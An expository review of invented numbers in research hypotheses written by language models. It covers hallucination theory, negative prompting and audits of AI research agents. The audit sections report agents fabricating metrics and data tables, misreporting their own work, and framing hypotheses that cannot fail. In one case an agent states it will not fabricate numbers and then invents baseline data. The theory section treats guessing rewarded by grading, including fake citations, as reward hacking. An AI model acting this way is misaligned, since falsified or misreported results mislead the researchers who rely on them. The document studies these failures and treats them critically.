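# Invented numbers in research hypotheses written by language models, and whether telling the model to avoid them helps

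## What a number in a hypothesis claims, and when it has no basis

Large language models, the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to write new text a fragment at a time. Scientists have begun to use them for hypothesis generation, which means asking the model to propose a testable claim about the world, with or without data or papers in the prompt (the text the user supplies). The proposals can include exact figures, such as a 47% higher risk, a correlation of 0.32, or a response rate of 61%. Some of these figures come from a published study. Others come from no study or dataset, and the model has written the sort of number that usually appears at that point in a scientific sentence.

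Some users try to prevent invented numbers by adding a line to the prompt that forbids quantities the model cannot verify. To judge whether the line helps, we need some idea of which numbers are acceptable in a hypothesis. Researchers include numbers in hypotheses for several reasons, and only some of those reasons require a completed study.

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model for a hypothesis about ageing and receives the sentence "high serum X raises dementia risk, HR 1.47 (95% CI 1.21 to 1.79)". Serum X is a fictitious blood marker, so nobody has measured it.

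### What happens when someone asks for a hypothesis

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) treats a request for a hypothesis as a draw from a probability distribution. The model learns this distribution, written q(H), implicitly from scientific literature, and it reflects how plausible each hypothesis is. The paper's system narrows the draw by giving the model a summary of a real dataset and a description of the tests the system can run. Without such material, the draw rests on plausibility alone, and a hazard ratio of 1.47 is plausible because epidemiology journals often report ratios of that size.

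A model that relies on plausibility can get some hypotheses right. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell how a pair such as a chemical and a gene were related. Each question had three possible answers: a relation in one direction, a relation in the other, or none. The models answered from their training alone or with a database of known relations, retrieved papers, or both. The right answers came from papers published later than any of that material. GPT-4o, the best of the four models and by now an old one, chose the right answer 62% of the time unaided and 67% with both kinds of help. The serum X sentence claims a size and a margin of error as well as a direction.

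The format that researchers request also determines where a number can go. A prompt in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks for a specific, testable and falsifiable hypothesis as a single declarative sentence and nothing else, which leaves little room to explain where a figure came from. The template in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models* (2026) has separate fields for the statement, the rationale, the verification method and the expected outcomes, so a guess about size has a natural place. The prompt in *Before the Action* (2026) comes closer to addressing the problem because it requires the strength of a claim to be in proportion to the evidence.

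### What the serum X sentence implies

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists the usual ones: Cohen's d (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations), correlations, and odds or risk ratios for yes-or-no outcomes. When the timing of the outcome also matters, researchers generally use the hazard ratio (HR), which is the event rate in one group divided by the rate in another. An HR of 1 means no difference, and an HR of 1.47 means that people with high serum X develop dementia at a 47% higher rate than people with low serum X.

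Tierney, Burdett and Fisher (2025), in *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis*, calculate a hazard ratio from a real ovarian cancer trial. The experimental group had 34 deaths, against 28.0 expected if both groups had died at the same rate. The control group had 24, against 29.9 expected. Dividing 34/28.0 by 24/29.9 gives a hazard ratio of 1.51. A hazard ratio is thus a summary of counted events and can't be calculated without them.

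The figures after "95% CI" are a confidence interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% describes a procedure. If researchers compute many such intervals from valid models, on average 95% of them will contain the true effect. The 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreading widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. Nobody ran the procedure for serum X, so the 95% has no basis.

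The width of the interval carries a further implication, and anyone with a calculator can extract it. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio, and on that scale a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample.) So

SE = (ln 1.79 − ln 1.21) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.392 / 3.92 ≈ 0.100

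The squared standard error is roughly one divided by the number of events in one group plus one divided by the number in the other. If the groups are of equal size and the events split about evenly, that sum is 4 divided by the total, which turns round to

events = 4 / SE² ≈ 401

Tierney and colleagues discuss a bladder cancer trial with a hazard ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.71 to 1.02. The same arithmetic on that interval gives about 468 deaths, close to the 485 recorded in the trial.

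The invented sentence therefore implies about 400 cases of dementia. If one participant in ten developed dementia during the study, it would have needed about 4,000 participants and years of follow-up. If "high" means the top quarter of the population instead of the top half, the same interval requires about 530 cases. Checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal that the numbers were invented, because 1.47 is almost exactly midway between 1.21 and 1.79 on the log scale, as it should be.

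### Five roles for a number

The same digits can be respectable or not depending on the role they play.

| Role | How it might read for serum X | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported finding | "A cohort study found an HR of 1.47" | A source that contains the figure, for this marker, outcome and population |
| Calculated value | "The attached records give an HR of 1.47" | The data, and a calculation that someone else can repeat |
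| Forecast | "Before any study, my estimate is an HR between 1.1 and 1.8" | A label, a stated basis and, in time, a record of how such estimates turned out |
| Design assumption | "The study should be able to detect an HR of 1.20" | An argument that a smaller effect would not matter, or that this size is realistic |
| Decision threshold | "Drop the hypothesis if the upper confidence limit falls below 1.20" | A choice made before the analysis, with reasons drawn from the cost of each kind of error |

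A number can move from one role to another, which is fine as long as readers can trace each step. *Association of antiretroviral regimen changes and tuberculosis preventive therapy with all-cause mortality*, a study of HIV patients in Ethiopia, starts with reported findings from an earlier cohort in which 20.8% of patients on antiretroviral drugs alone died, compared with 9.7% of those who also took preventive tuberculosis treatment. The study converts these percentages into a hazard ratio of 2.28, a calculated value, then uses that ratio as a design assumption to work out that it needs about 46 deaths. A reader can dispute the choice of cohort but can also redo the calculations, because the paper records the number's provenance, meaning where it came from.

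The most defensible design assumption is the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), the smallest effect that would matter in practice, which researchers fix before they analyse the data. It involves no prediction. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, distinguishes it from the expected effect size, which he says usually comes from a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies), a single previous study or a theoretical model. Published effect sizes can mislead because journals favour large effects. In one of his examples, taking a published result at face value gives a sample size of 17 participants per group, and correcting for that bias raises it to 73. For clinical trials, *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) recommends that the difference a trial is designed to detect be important or realistic, and that the protocol explain the choice.

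An invented hazard ratio of 1.47 does the most practical damage if a team uses it to decide how large a study should be. By the formula used in the Ethiopian study, a cohort with equal groups needs about 212 cases of dementia for an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.47, and about 945 for the same chance of detecting 1.20. If the true ratio is 1.20, a team that plans around 1.47 will have roughly a one in four chance of detecting the effect, and may well conclude that serum X is irrelevant.

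A threshold is justified by being set in advance. Greenland and colleagues distinguish the 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance, which researchers fix as part of the study design, from the P value they compare with it, which is a result they do not know until they compute it. A model can therefore propose a threshold for serum X without knowing anything about serum X, but it cannot propose a P value that way.

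### Wrong, unsupported and falsely precise

A wrong number differs from a figure that exists. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 6% when the official figure was 5.7%. Even with an official figure, whether 6% counts as wrong depends on the convention used, since 5.7 rounds to 6. Solatorio proposes a display system that checks each number against a stored record under a declared rule, such as exact match, rounding, or a tolerance when the text says "about".

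A number is unsupported if nobody can trace it to a source, supplied data or a stated calculation. It may still be correct. In Solatorio's system, for example, a correct figure of 5.7% gets no verification mark if the model doesn't link it to a record. Xiong and colleagues likewise score a hypothesis's groundedness, the share of the claims behind it that existing sources support, separately from whether the hypothesis turns out to be true. A number traced to a record can also be wrong, because the record may be mistaken.

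False precision means stating a number more exactly than its basis allows. Suppose two studies of a real marker report hazard ratios of 1.3 and 1.6, and a model, without pooling them, writes "HR 1.47". The studies support a raised risk of about that size, but not the second decimal. The serum X sentence is both unsupported and falsely precise. This combination is called hallucinated numerical precision, in which the exactness suggests a measurement that nobody made.

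The evidence is mixed on how much the exactness sways readers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews research in which people inferred from numbers that an estimate was based on measurement and expertise. But *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that people found risk estimates less believable when they had more decimal places. That experiment used personal risk figures from a calculator, and scientists may react differently to a ratio and its interval in their journals' standard notation.

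### Why a hypothesis is a special case

When a model summarises a published trial, a checker can compare the model's figures with those in the trial. Solatorio's definition of numeric hallucination, generated numbers that deviate from available data, fits this case. But if a new hypothesis predicts a value of 1.47 for serum X, a checker can't mark the number as wrong, because no one has recorded the true value. Requiring a source for the expected result would rule out every hypothesis worth testing.

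The sentence is misleading because it gives a ratio followed by a 95% confidence interval, which is how scientists report a completed analysis, and readers are entitled to take it as one. The same 1.47 would be legitimate as a forecast if the model openly labelled it as its own estimate of a result not yet known. Lakens considers it useful for researchers to state the effect they expect, even when the expectation is largely a guess. The model should also be honest about what the forecast is based on and give a range whose width matches that basis. Teigen cites a congruence principle from the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten, under which the precision of an estimate should reflect the uncertainty of what it predicts.

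Later confirmation would not give the original number a basis. Researchers can test a stated ratio against data, and *When AI Does Science* (2025) sensibly treats the output of KOSMOS, an autonomous AI research system, as preliminary hypotheses until test results are available. But if a cohort study in 2030 found a hazard ratio of 1.45 for serum X, the 400 cases implied in 2026 would still be fictitious.

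### What an instruction could change

Negative prompting means telling the model in the prompt what not to produce, in this case quantities it cannot verify. Negative instructions are common. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from public software projects and found at least one such instruction in about 31% of them. Some were meant to curb hallucination. A model may not follow them, however. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) found that one small model used a forbidden word in 44% of samples when that word was the strongly expected answer. The term also has an unrelated technical sense. In *Less is More* (2025), a "negative prompt" is a separate text describing unwanted content, and software steers the output away from that content during generation.

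Which of the five roles a ban on numbers covers depends on its wording. "Give no numbers" would remove the invented finding, but also any smallest effect of interest or decision threshold, which help make a hypothesis refutable. "Give no numbers you cannot verify" is better targeted, but it leaves unclear whether forecasts are allowed. The serum X hypothesis could be repaired in three ways.

With the number removed, the hypothesis becomes "People with high serum X develop dementia at a higher rate than people with low serum X." This wording doesn't imply that a study has been done. It also drops "raises", a causal word that a comparison of two groups could not support by itself. However, any ratio above 1, even 1.01, would fit the claim, and nobody can plan a sample size from it.

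A hypothesis can give a labelled range instead of a single number, for example "Forecast, not based on any data on serum X: the hazard ratio for dementia, high against low serum X, has about an 80% chance of lying between 1.1 and 1.8." Researchers can score this forecast once results are available. The range must not be labelled "95% CI", because it expresses a degree of belief and was not calculated from data. The model also supplied the 80%, and only a track record over many forecasts would show whether that figure is reliable.

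A hypothesis can use a placeholder where a number has no basis, as in "High serum X is associated with a higher rate of dementia, HR [TBD: no estimate exists; a cohort study would have to supply one]." A placeholder instruction tells the model to mark a missing quantity like this instead of filling it in. The explanation in the brackets matters because a bare "[TBD]" could suggest that an estimate exists but hasn't been looked up.

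## Theory: why models state exact numbers they cannot know

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the best-known explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper that develops their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that the first stage of training pushes a model towards errors on rarely mentioned facts, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

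Their theory covers facts of every kind, but it doesn't explain why a guess takes the form of a hazard ratio with two decimals and a confidence interval. The explanations for that have less evidence behind them.

### Errors from next-word training

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text in whatever way the training text makes likely. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will usually produce errors even if its training text contains none.

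The proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Let V be the set of true statements in some domain and E the set of plausible false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text and half are random members of E. Any language model can sit this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The theorem is then

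error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the statements in the training text give birthdays of obscure people, and the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It gives every date a low probability, so it fails to recognise these statements as true. Only half of the test consists of true statements, so these make up 10% of it, and doubling that error rate gives 20%. When the model generates text, about 20% of its output will also be statements it gives a low probability, and nearly all of those will be wrong, because only one of the 365 possible dates is right for each person.

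The argument requires the model's output to contain as many low-probability statements as real text does, and δ measures any mismatch. Next-word training keeps δ small, because a model with a mismatch could lower its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the property that stated or implied probabilities match actual frequencies.

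Some models make no errors but would be useless for generating hypotheses. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, consider a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. It makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1, so the inequality still holds. A model that only recites random sentences from its training text also makes no errors, and it passes the recognition test.

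### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are like the obscure birthdays. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which the paper calls the singleton rate, estimates how much the model has never seen.

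For birthdays, with N training examples, the theorem guarantees with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, the right-hand side is about 18% minus δ for 100 million examples and about 8% minus δ for a million. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

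This theorem applies only partly to hazard ratios. A ratio between 0.50 and 3.00 has 251 possible values at two decimals, about as many as a birthday. But the theorem assumes that every answer is equally likely beforehand, whereas published ratios cluster near 1 and their direction often follows from known biology. A model could therefore learn the rough size of an effect and still have almost no chance of getting the second decimal right. The training text contains no value for serum X, the invented blood marker in the earlier example.

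Repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Models have often invented references, even though authors, publishers and other scholars mention the same publications many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing such details. Models could misstate well-known trial results for the same reason.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. They trained very simple models, which choose each word from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Hallucination also increased with this share in larger models that they fine-tuned on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training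 examples, which deliberately worsens calibration, cut hallucination by up to 40%. The strength of the link between one-off facts and hallucination varied so much across models and datasets that they treat it as qualitative, so it is not a sound basis for predicting how often models invent hazard ratios.

### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Developers refine the base model with example answers and feedback in a stage called post-training, partly to reduce hallucinations. But most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may still score such an admission below a fair answer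 that contains factual errors.

Counting only right answers can rank a model above one that makes far fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. A leaderboard that counts right answers puts o4-mini first. The paper doesn't include a training experiment that changes the scoring and shows models hallucinating less as a result, so the link between leaderboards and model behaviour remains an argument about how developers choose between models.

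The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule inside the question, with a confidence threshold t. The published version gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives an equivalent rule that is easier to read: 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) if wrong. For a model whose chance of being right is c, the average score from answering is

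c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. Suppose a model is 10% sure of a hazard ratio that some trial has reported.

| Threshold t | Penalty if wrong | Average score from guessing at 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 |

The 2025 preprint lists the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, which is the value in the published paper. In the published version, the same guess at t = 0.75 earns 0.1 on average, compared with 0.75 for abstaining.

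A model's confidence in a number depends on how close the number must be to count as right. A model that is 10% sure of 1.47 might be 80% sure that the ratio lies between 1.1 and 2.0, and at t = 0.75 it should then give the range. The preprint similarly notes that a bluff about a date tends to be "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be safer. If the model presents 1.47 as the finding of a study on serum X, the claim cannot be right, because no such study exists.

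In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested stated thresholds on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold t rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

### Objections and replies

The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues, against some critics, that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A question-and-answer database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything it couldn't answer. In a talk with the same title, the speaker says that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

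*Innovation* (2026) proves a theorem relating a model's hallucination rate to how much probability the model gives to statements beyond its training text. In its framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond that text. The paper also finds that, without an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over unseen facts, an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough. The *Innovation* theorem is arguably more relevant to hypotheses, since a new hypothesis has to go beyond what is already written. However, the theorem concerns false statements, and an openly labelled forecast of a ratio is not a claim that someone has measured it.

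A competing explanation is that models have limited memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives this explanation and also describes a family of theories that treat a model as a lossy compressor of knowledge. Compression would explain half-remembered numbers well, since a model might retain that a trial found a moderately raised risk but lose the digits. It explains numbers about serum X less well, because there was never any information about serum X to compress.

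A more practical objection is that abstaining discards correct answers along with wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that calibration does not enable a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help it choose which answers to withhold. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They prefer to keep the answers and express doubt about them, and describe a suitably hedged error as "a hypothesis offered for consideration". This is close to the labelled forecast, so the objection is strong for numbers.

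Models may also fail to adjust to a stated threshold as the theory requires. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The small models responded to the explicit option to abstain but not to the stakes. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stakes, so the failure may be limited to smaller models.

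### Why the guess looks like a measurement

The simplest explanation, still a conjecture, is that models imitate scientific abstracts. In published papers, a number almost always follows the words "was associated with a higher risk of dementia (HR". Authors who have no estimate usually leave the sentence out rather than write that they have none. A model's training text therefore contains many sentences with an estimate and few that say the estimate is unknown.

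This fits the distinction that Kalai and colleagues draw between regular patterns, which a model learns well, and arbitrary facts, which it doesn't. The format of a hazard ratio is a regular pattern, as is the estimate's position midway between its confidence limits on the log scale, but the value itself is an arbitrary fact. A model can therefore write the serum X sentence in the correct form without having any basis for its numbers.

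There is better experimental evidence that requests for specific detail lead models to invent it, although the experiment tested citations rather than numbers. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, medicine and other academic subjects to 12 versions of open models. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the share of answers containing a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% in models that had been through post-training. The share was about 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length accounts for only part of the rise.

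Three base models, by contrast, fabricated less when asked for citations, but a fourth, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more. Base models rarely cited anything, partly because they are poor at following instructions. This is weak evidence against imitation alone as the explanation for fake references, since base models are trained purely to imitate text. However, the prompts were questions, and base models might fabricate more when completing a half-finished abstract.

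If numbers behave like citations, a model asked for a quantitative hypothesis will produce quantities whether or not any exist. Naboulsi's experiment does not test this. The prompts described earlier ask for testable claims or expected outcomes, which a researcher may read as a request for a figure. Grading rubrics could also encourage invented numbers. If a rubric gives one point for a quantitative prediction and the grader cannot check it, an invented ratio always earns the full point. On a factual test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.1 points on average, so guessing is rewarded even more under such a rubric than in Kalai and colleagues' analysis.

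Raters may also prefer precise text. Developers often train models on the preferences of people or of other models acting as judges. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and that the reward models used in training inherit this preference. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "concreteness", a preference for specific details including numerical values, among the known biases of model judges. *BiasScope* (2026) found that when Qwen3-8B, a small model, acted as a judge, it tended to favour answers that looked more precise even when the precision was wrong.

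The evidence is mixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favoured both vague statements and jargon more than people did. Naboulsi found that most of the increase in fabricated citations had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and before any training on preferences or rewards. Naboulsi concludes that reward could be the cause but that plain instruction-following would also explain the results. Experiments have therefore shown that judges are biased, but it is still a conjecture that this bias contributes to invented hazard ratios.

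### One value from a spread

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and software normally picks one fragment. After "HR 1." the model might give substantial probability to 2, 3, 4 and 5. The reader sees only the digit the software picked and a second digit picked the same way, so the result looks like a measurement to two decimals.

In the preprint's opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Any one of these answers would have looked like knowledge, but the differences between them show that the model did not know the date.

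Yona and colleagues define a model's intrinsic uncertainty about an answer as how likely it is to give a conflicting answer when asked again. The model's wording is faithful if it expresses a matching degree of doubt. For serum X, a user could ask for the hazard ratio in 50 separate conversations. If the answers ranged from 1.1 to 2.3, the second decimal of any single answer would be meaningless.

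A narrow spread would be harder to interpret. The model might return 1.3 nearly every time because that figure is common in epidemiology papers, regardless of serum X's actual effect. We already know that the model samples each number from many possible values, because that is how it produces text. Comparisons with real data are needed to determine whether the spread of sampled effect sizes carries any information about real effects.

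### What each explanation predicts about a ban on numbers

These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different expectations about whether an instruction such as "give no numbers you cannot verify" would help.

| Explanation | Standing | Expected result of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts are hard to learn | Theorem for base models, with experiments on film facts and biographies | The model drops some correct figures along with the invented ones, and keeps those it is wrongly sure of |
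| Tests reward guessing | Proof about scoring; the effect on training is an argument | The ban works better if it names an acceptable alternative, such as "no estimate exists" |
| Imitation of abstracts | Conjecture | Numbers creep back when the requested format still resembles an abstract |
| Prompts and rubrics ask for specifics | Experiment on citations; conjecture for numbers | Deleting the request for quantities helps more than adding a ban beside it |
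| Raters prefer precision | Mixed experiments on judges; conjecture for hypotheses | Numbers fall, but other precise-looking details may replace them |
| One value stands for a spread | Known property of sampling; the worth of the spread is untested here | False precision goes, and so does any information that a range would have kept |

Naboulsi's experiment provides some evidence that offering the model an alternative in the prompt helps. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% under the neutral prompt.

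A researcher could separate imitation from obedience by varying a prompt's format independently of whether it asks for a number. One prompt would ask for the serum X hypothesis as the closing sentence of an abstract, without mentioning quantities. Another would ask for the hypothesis and an expected effect size in a plain question, as if to a colleague. The first prompt should produce more invented ratios if imitation is the stronger influence, and the second should produce more if obedience is.

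## Audits: how often models invent or misplace numbers in scientific work

An audit checks whether the claims in finished outputs can be traced to a source, without changing the prompt that produced them. The most detailed audits of numbers examine papers by AI research agents, which are language models with software that lets them run code, save files and carry out a long project unaided. An auditor can use the saved files to look up where each number came from.

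### Real results in the wrong place

In the public benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each tried to write follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge graded each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed its integrity check. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed all 540 judgments to find out why so few passed.

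Overt cheating was rare, and only 1% of the checks for hard-coded results failed. Most failures came from papers that misdescribed the work. Of the checks comparing the paper with the code, 52% failed, and 38% of the checks on whether numbers were traceable failed. In one typical case, the agent reported 400 rounds of training, but its logs recorded 320. The overall pass rate is less informative because it depends on the judge. The first AI judge passed 6 of 30 submissions, and a second passed 12 of the same 30.

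Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide better evidence, having labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 actual results, 158 were traceable: the agent's files gave that value for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and 6 did not appear at all. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already verified. After correcting for this, roughly 23% to 31% of the results lacked support, and about four in five of those appeared elsewhere in the agent's files.

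One agent reported the baseline's score as the score of its own method. Another reported a standard deviation as an error rate. A third said a quantum circuit had grown by a factor of 1.57, but the only matching entry in its files was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

The timing example points to a weakness in the four-in-five figure. The agents' files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by shifting each reported number slightly, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590, so that it was certainly wrong. About 87% of the shifted values still matched a number in the files. Invented numbers would therefore usually have a match too, and the annotators would have put them in the "wrong source" group. The swapped baseline score looks like a real mix-up, but four in five is best treated as an upper limit on the share of unsupported numbers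 that were misplaced.

Some of the six numbers with no match came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so the missing matches don't prove invention either.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The automatic checker uses fixed rules and no language model. It handles each number in three steps:

1. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to the reported number.
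2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the label on each matching entry, and scores the overlap.
3. It repeats the scoring with up to ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the number only if the real value beats every altered one and its score is at least 0.12.

The score in the second step is

score = shared words / (√(distinct words in both) × √(words around the number))

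If a sentence has nine relevant words, a file label has four, and they share three, there are ten distinct words in all and the score is 3 / (√10 × 3), or about 0.32. In one real case, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. Its files had an entry labelled with the same words and the value 0.87487, so the checker certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker did not certify the number.

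These are the results for the 211 hand-labelled numbers:

| | Traceable by hand | Not traceable by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by the checker | 78 | 7 |
| Not certified | 80 | 46 |

A certificate is good evidence, since 78 of 85 certified numbers (92%) were traceable. A missing certificate is weak evidence of an error, because rejecting every uncertified number would discard 80 sound results to catch 46 bad ones. Many of the sound results went uncertified because they shared a sentence with several other numbers, which diluted the word overlap. In an ordinary submission, the checker would certify only about 23% of the results. The share in the table is higher because of how Alfaqeeh and colleagues drew the sample.

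Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labelled the numbers using the same evidence. It recognised 95% of the traceable ones but also accepted 19 of the 47 with the wrong source. A model that reviews another model's output can therefore accept a real value in the wrong place.

Across the 99 submissions the checker could process, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers from one OpenAI agent, 63% from another, and 8% to 17% from each of the other seven. These shares are lower bounds because the checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers, but it was no more likely to miss traceable numbers from the weaker agents than from the stronger ones. One of the seven, Claude Opus 5.5, did well with the AI judge even though the checker certified 14% of its numbers. The judge examined only two or three figures per submission, usually prominent ones, and a paper can get those right even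 if its other numbers are hard to trace.

### What an agent did when the data were missing

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks, mostly taken from recent papers. An AI judge with access to the code, logs and data from all 800 runs sorted the failures into 45 types. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge caught 81% of the failures the experts found, and 85% of its findings agreed with theirs. The paper does not report accuracy for each type, so the counts for rarer failures are less certain.

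The judge found fabricated results, such as invented metrics or data tables, in 3 of the 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of the 100 by Qwen3.7-Max. Claims that nobody could trace to the code or logs were much more common, appearing in 60.5% of all runs. In both audits, reports often didn't match the work behind them, and outright invention was less frequent. Better models may reduce invention more than they reduce mismatches, since the strongest systems invented far less evidence but made other unsupported claims about as often as the rest.

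In one run, an agent using MiniMax-M3 was in a position much like that of a model asked for a hypothesis without data. It was doing a meta-analysis and needed average weight gains from published feeding trials. For one source, its web tool returned a message that the numbers were in images it could not read, followed by: "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers." The agent then wrote code that assumed a weight gain of about 2,800 g in the control group and worked out averages for the other groups from incomplete descriptions. It combined these with other studies' figures, some of them real, to calculate Hedges' g, a standardised difference similar to Cohen's d.

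The calculation gave an effect of +0.29 at a 5% dose (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.94) and −2.55 at a 15% dose (P = 0.047). It may have been correct, but its inputs were guesses and its results looked like measurements. The agent called the step a "reconstruction" in its code, which a reader of the final effect sizes could easily miss. The first interval is also worth checking, because its midpoint is 0.435 and the usual formula would centre it on 0.29. Some methods give lopsided intervals, so the mismatch does not prove an error.

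Agents can also report falsely precise numbers from real data. In another run, an agent compared company ratings from several providers and reported correlations of exactly 1.000 and −1.000. These correlations were perfect because some pairs of providers had only two companies in common, and two points always lie on a straight line.

The numbers that define a test can also make it meaningless. One agent proposed that a combination of three technologies was an "emerging frontier" in research, and said it would be wrong only if more than 50% of papers already covered all three and the field had a mature core. The agent's own count was about 0.67%, so far below the threshold that the hypothesis could not fail. The judge found hypotheses protected from refutation in this way in 44.6% of runs.

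### Models rarely propose that nothing is going on

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured how often models propose null hypotheses, which state no effect, no difference or no relationship (for example, a hazard ratio of 1). They gave 26 models the background and research question from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, asked for hypotheses, and used a text classifier to identify the null ones. Null hypotheses were rare in the preprints and even rarer in every model's suggestions, including those from systems that could search the web.

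The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human hypotheses came from finished papers. Their authors already knew the results, and some may have written a null hypothesis because they had found no effect. Bao and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that scientists publish positive findings more readily and that models learn from what they publish. This is consistent with the conjecture that models imitate abstracts.

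The bias toward predicting an effect matters even when each number is plausible. Imagine 100 new blood markers, 80 of which have no relation to dementia. If a model predicts a raised or lowered risk for 95 of them, at least 75 of its predictions are wrong, whatever numbers it attaches. A ban on unverifiable numbers would change "HR 1.47" to "a higher rate" but leave the mistaken claim of an effect in place.

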